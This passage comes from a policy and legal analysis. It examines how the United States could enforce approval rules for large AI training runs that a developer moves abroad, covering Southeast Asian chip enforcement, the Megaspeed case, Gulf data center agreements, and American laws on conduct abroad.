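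### Malaysian controls on chips and customers

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a Strategic Trade Permit. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) explains that the requirement rests on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision that can apply to goods not on the control list. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an item could be misused or put to a restricted use must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it or moving it through Malaysia.

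The restricted uses are narrow. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the purpose is to control chips that may help with weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, adds in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* that the government was responding to concern about companies sending chips through Malaysia to get around American controls. These two purposes do not always cover the same exports. A trader who shipped H100s to a Chinese online retailer would undermine American controls but could argue that the chips had nothing to do with weapons. The ministry's announcement covers all exports of the chips, so the ministry evidently reads section 12 broadly, but a court might not.

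The more important limit for the American developer is that the permit rule applies only to chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. The developer's chips would stay in Johor, and only the weights would leave. The Act also covers technology sent electronically, so Malaysia could in theory use section 12 against a transfer of weights if it suspected that the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Officials would have little basis for suspecting this of a company copying its own model home to California.

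Malaysia made broader promises in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025, agreeing to cooperate on export controls and keep its companies from undermining U.S. export controls. Those terms help the United States when chips go missing. They would help with a training run only if the United States had made its approval rule part of its export controls, for example through a condition on chip licenses.

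Two days after BIS announced the remote-access rule on November 16, 2026, Malaysian Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data center operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants reselling or reexporting chips in violation of American rules, and that it "cannot simply accuse" and would need shipping records before it could act.

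On November 24, hours after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would notify every data center operator in the country. Tan reports that the authority would advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. The ministry did not announce a penalty for ignoring this advice, but operators have strong commercial reasons to follow it because they need American chips and spare parts.

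### Singapore's fraud prosecution

Singapore has gone further than its neighbors in prosecuting people. Its police raided several locations on February 26, 2025, after an anonymous tip, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. The investigation covered 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

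The main charges allege lies to server suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy by three officers of Aperia, a group of Singapore technology companies. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. Another man allegedly told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers it bought and lease them out. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the servers went on to Malaysia.

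Prosecutors charged a fifth person on November 13, 2026. The police say that two companies he helped run acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and that he had reason to believe the servers came from fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The authorities believe the servers contained Nvidia chips but have not stated this as fact. If each server held eight H100s, the total would be about 7,300 chips, less than 5% of the cluster in the example.

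By mid-November, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, but no verdict had been reported. Police had seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. According to Singapore Law Watch, Aperia's chief executive and the group's companies are contesting all the charges, and their lawyers want the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account.

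K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the case was unrelated to possible evasion of American export controls. He explains in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) that a false statement in Singapore about where the servers were going would break Singapore law, whatever American law required. He also said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

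The government has kept to this position. In November 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", though it expects companies to take them into account and will prosecute fraud used to evade them.

Singapore Customs took part in the investigation. Traders must declare goods they bring through the country, and a false declaration is an offense. Customs can require permits for military and dual-use goods on a list that follows international agreements. These powers depend on goods physically entering Singapore. But according to AsiaOne, a minister said in 2025 that products delivered there accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipments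 into the country.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, a Singapore offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It took its present name in March 2023, when it was acquired by a company named after Alice Huang, a businesswoman also known as Huang Le. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, has owned it since November 2023. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. At the price Indosat paid for its GB200 servers, that sum would buy about 106,000 of the chips, more than the 64,000 the example run needs.

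American agencies say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 requested Nvidia's records of sales to the company, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed separately since February 2025 for possible false declarations about servers. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says it learned of the American interest only on June 24, 2025, when BIS visited Megaspeed to check on chips after delivery.

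Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport to stop her from leaving. They suspected that the servers had gone from Malaysia to another country, contrary to declarations in Singapore, and needed foreign records to prove it. The ministry says Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that American authorities provided little help despite repeated requests from July 2025 onward.

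In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

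The case became a public scandal in November 2026 after reports of an affair between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on November 12. American officials suspect her of spying for China. China calls the claim "groundless", according to *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Straits Times, 2026), and Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage. Singaporean and American officials discussed Megaspeed in Washington that week and agreed to keep talking, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026).

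On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by American export rules, which BIS will refuse by default. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, and notes that BIS does not claim in the rule that any diversion happened.

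The others are Swiftdata, the Malaysian companies Speedmatrix and MSFusion, Megaspeed's Thai and Indonesian subsidiaries, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS listed the Indonesian subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia. The Malaysian trade ministry replied that it had no record of such a company there.

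The accusations against Megaspeed combine two activities that the law treats differently. Ang, for example, reports an allegation that the company "funneled" more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies. Sending restricted chips to China without a license would break American law, but keeping the chips in Malaysia and renting them to a Chinese company was generally legal until November 2026.

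| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed helped move restricted chips to China | American officials, as a suspicion | Unproven; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Megaspeed made false declarations about servers | Singapore's police, as a suspicion | Still under investigation |
| Alice Huang committed an offense over the declarations | Singapore's police, as an earlier suspicion | Insufficient evidence |
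| Alice Huang gave the police inaccurate information | Singapore's police, as a conclusion | Warning and entry ban, but no trial |
| Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba | The New York Times | Reported; not necessarily illegal at the time |
| Megaspeed could become involved in diverting chips | BIS | Official reason for the blacklisting |

Finding someone to hold responsible could also be difficult. Megaspeed and Swiftdata have the same sole director, whose whereabouts are unclear, and reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm, according to Liang. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

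### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand has mostly made promises. Ang reports that after the November rule, Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub between the United States and China and would scrutinize companies more closely, "especially data centers". Thailand's approach will probably matter more as TikTok and other Chinese-owned companies build there.

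Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how the rule would affect them. Its raid on PT Megaspeed found unused server racks with no GPUs, which suggests the company never installed the chips there. The raid produced physical evidence that an American agency could not have collected by itself, but it did not show where the chips went.

### The record so far

The table covers enforcement action that has become public. Other investigations may be confidential.

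| Country | Known action | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Charged five people and six companies over servers; investigating Megaspeed | No reported verdict; about S$56 million in assets seized or frozen; one warning and entry ban |
| Malaysia | Created a permit rule; investigating Megaspeed's local unit and checking for reexports; warned data centers | No reported penalty |
| Indonesia | Raided PT Megaspeed | Empty racks; no reported penalty |
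| Thailand | Promised closer scrutiny | No reported penalty |

Even Singapore's enforcement has been slow compared with a training run. Its police took eight months after interviewing Huang to decide they lacked the evidence to charge her, long enough for a developer to finish two 90-day runs. However, following servers through several countries is much harder than finding a run in one building, and a government would not have to wait for a verdict to stop a run.

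A shortage of inspectors is also less of a problem for policing frontier training than for policing smuggling. A team that visited one of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers each week would need more than a year to see them all, and a smuggler could move chips between visits. But only a handful of sites in the region could complete the example run, so inspectors would have fewer to check. Officials already visit data centers, and Malaysia's trade ministry has described its visits to sites that Speedmatrix occupied as regular monitoring.

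Inspectors would need different skills to find unapproved training runs than to find smuggled chips. They can look for smuggled chips by counting servers and checking serial numbers. To find an unapproved run, they would have to identify the customer, add up its chip use from billing records and ask the American regulator whether it had approved the run.

### Law and motive for enforcing a training rule

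The host has no obvious way to stop the American developer under the laws behind these cases. Malaysia's permit rule applies when chips are exported from or pass through the country, and Singapore's fraud charges depend on false statements. A developer that gave its real name, rented chips that stayed in place and trained a model without American approval would break neither law. None of the four countries is known to require its own approval for large training runs.

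Singapore's fraud law could still help the United States indirectly. American chip suppliers could ask every buyer to state that it would not host a large training run without proof of American approval. If a Singapore buyer made that statement to get the chips while planning to host a run without such proof, prosecutors could treat the statement much like the alleged lies to Dell and Super Micro. Singapore would be enforcing its own law, which is consistent with its refusal to enforce other countries' controls. This approach would work poorly for chips already in place or for an operator that made an honest promise and later changed its mind.

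A notice to data centers, like the one Malaysia issued, might be a faster method. The United States could name a developer that lacked approval, and Malaysia's investment authority could advise operators not to serve it. BIS could not put the developer on the Entity List, which is for foreign parties, but it could threaten to list a foreign operator that hosted the run. Malaysia reacted to the Megaspeed listing within hours and without a new law. It might do the same for a training rule if its access to chips were at stake.

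Such a threat would probably succeed, given the amounts of money involved. Renting GB200s for the example run would cost about $0.7 billion, and most of that would go to the owner of the chips, who may not be Malaysian. The data center and cloud investment Malaysia approved in nine months was worth more than 40 times as much. If hosting one run put future chip deliveries at risk, the government would have a strong reason to stop it.

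Without American pressure, host countries have little motive to enforce training-stage rules. A dangerous model could harm people in any country, so Malaysia would gain something from preventing its development. But Malaysia would share that benefit with the rest of the world while bearing the loss of business alone, and the developer might move to Batam or Thailand. Every host in the region has the same reason to let another country refuse first.

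The November rule exempts American companies in the region and directs operators to look for Chinese owners, so these governments have also learned to see American customers as safe. A Malaysian official who learned that a well-known American company had rented a cluster in Johor would probably be pleased. To persuade that official to intervene, the United States would first have to know about the training run and then say clearly that it objected.

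An international agreement on training would give host governments a better reason to enforce training rules. Singapore already bases its list of controlled goods on multilateral agreements and does not enforce controls that one country imposes alone. If Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand joined the same agreement, a country that refused a training run would have less reason to fear losing the business to a neighbor.

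## American operators abroad and the Gulf agreements

When a host government will not act, the home government can still give orders to the company that runs the data center, if that company is one of its own. American officials could send Oracle's headquarters an order about a cluster in Abu Dhabi without Emirati help. The Gulf is a good test of this kind of control because American companies are due to run much of the largest AI capacity planned there, but companies backed by the Emirati and Saudi governments lead the projects.

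### How an order reaches a foreign data center

At a foreign data center, one company may own the building and another the chips, while an operator runs the machines and a tenant trains a model on them. The operator controls customer accounts and the software that assigns chips to jobs, so an American operator's staff in Seattle can often suspend a customer at a data center in Johor. Congress could therefore require American operators to ask for proof of approval before running large training jobs at any of their sites, including those abroad.

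American law already reaches data that American providers store abroad. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a warrant could not make Microsoft hand over emails it kept in Ireland. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data under their control wherever they store it. China has similar laws, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, and the UAE and other countries saw such laws as eroding their sovereignty over data.

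A host government that objected to American rules could forbid the operator's local subsidiary to obey them, as the EU did in 1996 for certain American sanctions. The operator would then have to break one country's law. The owner of the building could also lock out the operator's staff and try to run the machines itself. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate such claims of jurisdiction with host governments.

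### How much foreign compute American companies operate

Richardson and colleagues built their dataset of 775 projects by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". When the answer was unclear, they searched Google and trade databases. Researchers checked each entry by hand. The dataset covers 123 countries and $360 billion of investment, including projects not yet built.

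The study counts a company as an operator if it manages the site or sells cloud services from it. The researchers started from a list of familiar companies sorted by headquarters, with Amazon and Equinix under the United States and Huawei under China. They then confirmed each company's role and left out those that had only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
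|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran relatively few projects, but these were large. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of investment was 75%. Because some operators are unknown, the true share could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them were American, to 84%, if all were.

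The researchers also estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the world's compute. They add the 54% located in the country to 48% of the 46% located abroad. The estimate assumes that the sample represents all foreign compute and that a dollar buys the same computing power everywhere. They warn that 76% could be too high because China publishes little about its data centers.

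The study's definition of an operator, which covers both Equinix and Amazon, is too broad for enforcing a training rule. Equinix mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines, so it could disconnect a tenant but might know little about what the tenant is computing. Amazon runs the machines itself and bills for their use, so it could check whether a large job has been approved. The dataset also ends in 2024, before the Gulf agreements, and an average over hundreds of projects is a poor guide to the few sites that can host a frontier run.

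### The agreements and the chip approvals

The United States and the UAE announced a technology partnership and a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said at the time that American companies would operate the data centers. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

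Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI with the United States during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, the main Saudi AI company.

The first approvals covered limited numbers of chips. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had licenses to ship chips equivalent to 81,900 A100s to the UAE. That is about 26,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of what the example run needs. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. A cluster of 35,000 GB300s, which are about as fast as GB200s in 16-bit arithmetic, would take five and a half months to complete the example run.

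In July 2026, BIS loosened its chip export rules much further for the UAE. Chips going there still normally need a license, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists recipients that can now get them without one. The rule does not limit how many chips they can receive.

| Recipient in the UAE | New chips without a license? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
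| Government agencies, including the military | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | Expires April 6, 2027; they must apply to keep it unless they become American companies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| Any other company | No | Can ask for approval; the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days |

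This export rule makes the UAE a more practical place for several developers to avoid an approval rule. If the developer in the example were OpenAI or Google, it could ship 64,000 of its own GB200s to Abu Dhabi without a license. Anthropic is not on the list, but it could probably rent chips there from Amazon or Google. The export rule requires every "end user" to be on the list, but a tenant that never receives the chips probably does not count as one.

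The approvals do not override BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users. The November 2026 rule on remote access is one of these, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi would still need a license to serve a large Chinese customer. Saudi Arabia has no comparable list. xAI would therefore need a license to send chips to a site in Riyadh but not to one in Abu Dhabi.

### Capacity planned and running

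Most of the capacity in the Gulf plans does not exist yet.

| Project | Planned power | Progress | Expected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | First 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026 | OpenAI; Emirati agencies and companies |
| xAI and Humain, Saudi Arabia | 500 megawatts | Announced November 2025 | xAI |
| Humain and Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | Up to 84 megawatts | First phase due in late 2026, larger ones from mid-2027 | An unnamed American customer (50 megawatts) and others |

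OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, which G42 is building. The Straits Times reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Serving those users would take up chips that could otherwise be used for training.

The xAI site would have more than twice the power that the example's cluster needs. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not identify the customer for the 50 megawatts in the smaller project. Hancock puts that project at about 27,000 chips. If the customer gets chips in proportion to its share of the power, and they are as fast as GB200s, the example run would take it about a year. Humain plans to have more than 6 gigawatts in the long term and says it is on schedule despite the war with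 Iran, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The war has made the region a riskier place to train. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services there were still disrupted in September. Iran also named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. Six people familiar with the plans for Stargate UAE told Reuters that the UAE was revising them. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the UAE would probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites and might put some of it underground. Splitting the campus would make it harder to assemble one very large cluster, and underground sites would be harder for outsiders to measure from satellite images.

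### Security conditions and enforcement

The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but has published few details about them. G42 says its chips operate under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that follows BIS guidelines (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 removed its Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and later built monitoring into its data centers to American specifications.

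American officials treat this system as a reason to keep supplying chips. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance" after a March 2026 meeting. The department also said that the Regulated Technology Environment was already operating and that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture" as an extra mechanism. The public descriptions do not explain whether the monitoring records who rents the chips or how much computation each customer does. A regulator would need both pieces of information to find an unapproved run.

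Even less information is public about enforcement. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but no penalty against G42 or Humain over these approvals is publicly known. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the head of BIS considers the bureau's enforcement staff too small. A single officer could visit the few Gulf sites big enough for a frontier run, but would struggle to interpret months of usage records without technical help.

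Critics doubt that G42 is trustworthy enough for these privileges. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory", and Semafor reports that the company ended its business with Chinese companies in November 2023. This dispute, like nearly all the security conditions, is about China. Even a well-run system for keeping Chinese users out could admit an American company that is avoiding a safety rule.

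### Validated end users

BIS also has a standing program for approving foreign recipients. A *validated end user* is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a new license each time. In return, the company keeps to agreed conditions and lets American officials inspect its site. BIS began the program in 2007 and, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, extended it to data centers in October 2024.

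The AI Diffusion Rule split the data center program into two types of authorization. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for a universal authorization to build almost anywhere, while companies from most other countries could apply for a national one, tied to a particular host country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that large American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half their computing power at home, and that applicants had to plan how to limit Chinese equipment. The rule was not enforced, but the July 2026 list for the UAE similarly approves named companies in advance.

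Under BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the company that owns the chips files the application, even if other companies own the building, guard it or have access to the machines. The applicant has to name those companies, and BIS may require written assurances from them. To support a training rule, BIS could likewise require a large tenant to give written assurance that its regulator had approved its training run.

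### Applying the terms to a tenant's training run

None of the published Gulf terms requires a tenant to follow its home country's training rules. The best way for the United States to add such a requirement would depend on who operated the cluster.

Congress could order Oracle or Microsoft to check for approval at a site it runs for another company. The duty would apply to chips already in place, and a large American company would probably comply without an inspection.

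At a site that G42 runs, BIS could make the check a condition of G42's approval. The obvious time to do so is the expiry date in April 2027, when G42 will need something from the United States. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and it could probably use the same exemption to change the terms sooner.

Neither method adds much when the developer operates its own cluster, as xAI or OpenAI might, because no independent company would be checking the developer's jobs. The government would have to rely on a duty on the developer itself or on monitoring by the site's owner.

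Countries other than the United States would have even less control. If France required approval for large runs and a French developer rented a cluster from Oracle in Abu Dhabi, France could put pressure on Oracle's French business, but G42 doesn't need chip licenses from France. France would have to ask the United States to include French approval in the terms of its Gulf agreements.

### Bargaining power

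The Gulf states want AI to provide growth as they move away from oil and gas, and they offer developers land and plentiful energy. But they depend on foreign partners, which is the main reason to think the region would be a poor refuge from training-stage rules. G42 has already given up Chinese suppliers and accepted American monitoring to get chips. According to The Next Web, its executives have also held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep its access to chips after April 2027. G42 would therefore be unlikely to risk a $30 billion project for one tenant's training run, which would bring in about $0.7 billion in rent.

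The UAE's defenses also depend on the United States. Stargate UAE is near an air base that hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked the base. The UAE would have strong reasons to agree if an American president asked it to stop an unapproved run.

However, American officials cannot threaten G42 without diplomatic consequences. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The UAE has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, according to the Federal Register, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) links the country's improved export-control status to its support in the war against Iran. A future administration would have to decide whether enforcing a training rule was worth a dispute with the UAE.

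The UAE may also gain influence over the developers. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds from the region were discussing joining a possible $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. If they invested, the UAE's state funds could own part of a company whose training run the UAE was supposed to stop. The UAE might welcome the run, or use the American objection to bargain for more chips.

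Both sides of this argument describe real pressures, but the record so far favors the UAE. In eight months, BIS went from approving a limited number of chips for G42 to letting it receive them without a license or a cap. The remaining conditions mainly concerned China, which both governments had agreed to exclude. To enforce an American training rule at a G42 site, the president would have to use diplomatic influence in support of a domestic safety law, and a president who disliked that law could easily decline.

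A statute that applied directly to American operators would depend less on the president's relations with Abu Dhabi. Oracle's lawyers would have to advise it to comply even if nobody in Washington raised the matter with the UAE. If G42 did sell a majority stake to American companies, Congress could also write the statute to cover foreign operators under American control, which would then include G42, the UAE's leading AI company.

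## Controls on what nationals and their companies do abroad

A statute aimed at American operators would not cover a data center that G42 runs for itself. The United States could instead regulate the developer, which remains an American company wherever its computers are. US law already regulates what American nuclear engineers, investors, and companies with business in Iran do abroad. But these laws treat foreign subsidiaries very differently, and a training rule that copied one with weak coverage of subsidiaries would be easy to avoid.

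### The nationality principle

*Blackmer v. United States* (1932) is the leading American case on a state's power to regulate its nationals abroad. Henry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, refused to come home to testify in trials over the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A 1926 statute let judges subpoena Americans abroad through a U.S. consul. Blackmer ignored two subpoenas, and a court in Washington fined him $60,000. The Supreme Court upheld the fines, holding that an American living abroad remains bound by the country's "laws made applicable to his situation".

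The government did not need France's help, because its own consul delivered the subpoenas and the statute let the court seize Blackmer's property in the United States. A developer that trains in Malaysia but keeps its bank accounts and executives in California would be in a similar position.

Other countries can use the same principle without controlling any chips. France, for example, could require French developers to get approval for training runs in Abu Dhabi. But French criminal law applies to lesser offenses by French citizens abroad only if the host country punishes them too, so France would have to choose the offense carefully.

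International law generally gives a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. A subsidiary that an American developer incorporates in the UAE is therefore Emirati, even if the developer owns all of it.

### The presumption against reach abroad

Congress can regulate Americans abroad, but a particular statute does not necessarily do so. Courts presume that federal law applies only within the United States, even when the defendant is American, and this presumption could limit the FRONTIER Act. The Supreme Court developed the modern test for applying it in three cases.

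In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in New York for securities fraud. This is the case in which the Court found a general reference to foreign commerce too vague to overcome the presumption. *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a lawsuit over an alleged money-laundering scheme, set out two steps:

1. The court asks whether Congress clearly applied the provision to conduct abroad.
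2. If it did not, the court identifies the conduct that the provision focuses on and asks whether that conduct happened in the United States.

*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) made the second step stricter. An American manufacturer had won about $96 million for trademark infringement, mostly over sales outside the United States. The Court set the award aside because the infringing conduct itself has to take place in the country, and effects there are not enough.

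If Congress prohibited unapproved training without mentioning foreign conduct, the government would fail at the first step of the extraterritoriality test. At the second, it could not rely on the danger the model posed to Americans, because that is an effect rather than conduct. It could argue that engineers in California started and controlled the run, but the developer would answer that the computation took place in Johor. Congress could avoid this dispute by prohibiting people from directing an unapproved run, since the directing happens in California, but the developer could then move those people abroad.

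An express clause on foreign conduct is safer, provided Congress attaches it to the right provision. Weeks after *Morrison*, Congress tried to restore the government's power to bring fraud cases over foreign transactions. It amended a section on the courts' jurisdiction instead of the fraud prohibition, and lawyers argued for years about whether this had worked. Courts also examine each provision separately. In *RJR Nabisco*, the Supreme Court held that parts of a racketeering statute applied abroad, but that its private right to sue required an injury in the United States. An approval rule would need to state clearly that its inspection and record-keeping powers apply abroad, as well as its ban.

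### Help with weapons and military intelligence

BIS controls some work that Americans do abroad, even when it involves no American chips or software. Section 744.6 of the export regulations, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR), requires a license to "support" work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or military intelligence. The countries covered vary with the activity. Support includes any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help such work. An American who writes software for a Chinese military-intelligence agency therefore needs a license, which BIS refuses by default.

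In October 2022, BIS extended the rule to certain Americans who ship or service equipment for advanced chip factories in China. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, BIS exempted individual Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from China or another listed country owns a majority of the employer. Clerical workers are also exempt from the chip-factory controls.

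The export-control statute's definition of a United States person, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, resembles the one in the 2024 KYC proposal and does not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Section 744.6 therefore does not cover a foreign subsidiary as a company, although it still covers the subsidiary's American employees. Congress could have included foreign subsidiaries, as it did in the same statute's rules against joining foreign boycotts, which cover those that an American company controls in fact.

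BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) applied the rule to AI training. Americans may need a license for work that helps train a model for a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, but only if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An engineer who helps ByteDance train a consumer chatbot would not need a license on this ground. The statement is guidance, not a regulation, but Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* notes that it can give companies the "knowledge" that triggers a license requirement.

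This policy would not cover the American developer in the example because the developer trains for itself. Its model might help someone make a biological weapon, but that general capability doesn't mean the developer knows a weapons program will use the model. A training rule could use the policy's broad definition of support, but it would need to apply to the training run regardless of what the developer planned to do with the model.

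### Nuclear assistance

The Energy Department's rules on foreign nuclear work, known as Part 810, are closer to an approval rule because they require permission in advance. The Atomic Energy Act bars people under American jurisdiction from taking part, even indirectly, in producing plutonium and certain kinds of uranium abroad without authorization. To authorize an activity, the Secretary of Energy must find that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States".

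Part 810 authorizes much civil reactor work in listed countries in advance. Companies must get case-by-case approval to do such work in other countries, or to help with enrichment or reprocessing anywhere. An approval rule for AI training could use the same structure, with general permission for smaller training runs and individual review above a threshold.

Part 810 also covers what subsidiaries, contractors and licensees do abroad under an American's direction or control. If a similar rule applied to AI training, an American developer could not avoid it by paying an Emirati contractor to train the model.

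The Justice Department used the nuclear rules to prosecute Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer who recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned power company without authorization. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to two years in prison. The experts mostly provided knowledge and advice, so the case is a useful precedent for controlling engineers who work on a foreign cluster.

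### Investment in Chinese AI companies

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), in force since January 2025, already uses training compute to decide which foreign investments Americans may make. It restricts investment in companies from China, Hong Kong and Macau that develop certain chips, quantum technology or AI. An investor must notify the department if the company develops a model trained with more than 10²³ operations. The investment is prohibited if the model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if it trains mainly on biological sequences. If the model is for military or surveillance use, the notification requirement or the prohibition can apply regardless of training compute.

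These thresholds apply to the Chinese company's model. The American developer could train at 5×10²⁶ FLOP in Malaysia, 50 times the limit for investments, without triggering the rule. If it set up a subsidiary in China to do the same training, the rule would probably prohibit the project because it would create a covered Chinese company.

The rule makes American parents responsible for their foreign subsidiaries' compliance. A parent that holds more than half of the votes or the board's voting power must report the subsidiary's notifiable investments and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. The Treasury Department considers the parent's use of its shareholder rights, its internal controls, and its training and audits when judging those steps. The rule also bars American executives of foreign companies from "knowingly directing" a prohibited deal, but an executive can comply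 by staying out of the negotiations and the decision.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which expires after seven years. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on investments* (2025) lets the Treasury Department prohibit deals by an American "including its controlled foreign entities", which is more direct than a duty to take reasonable steps. The Act also extends the restriction on directing foreign companies' deals to deals that require only notification, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

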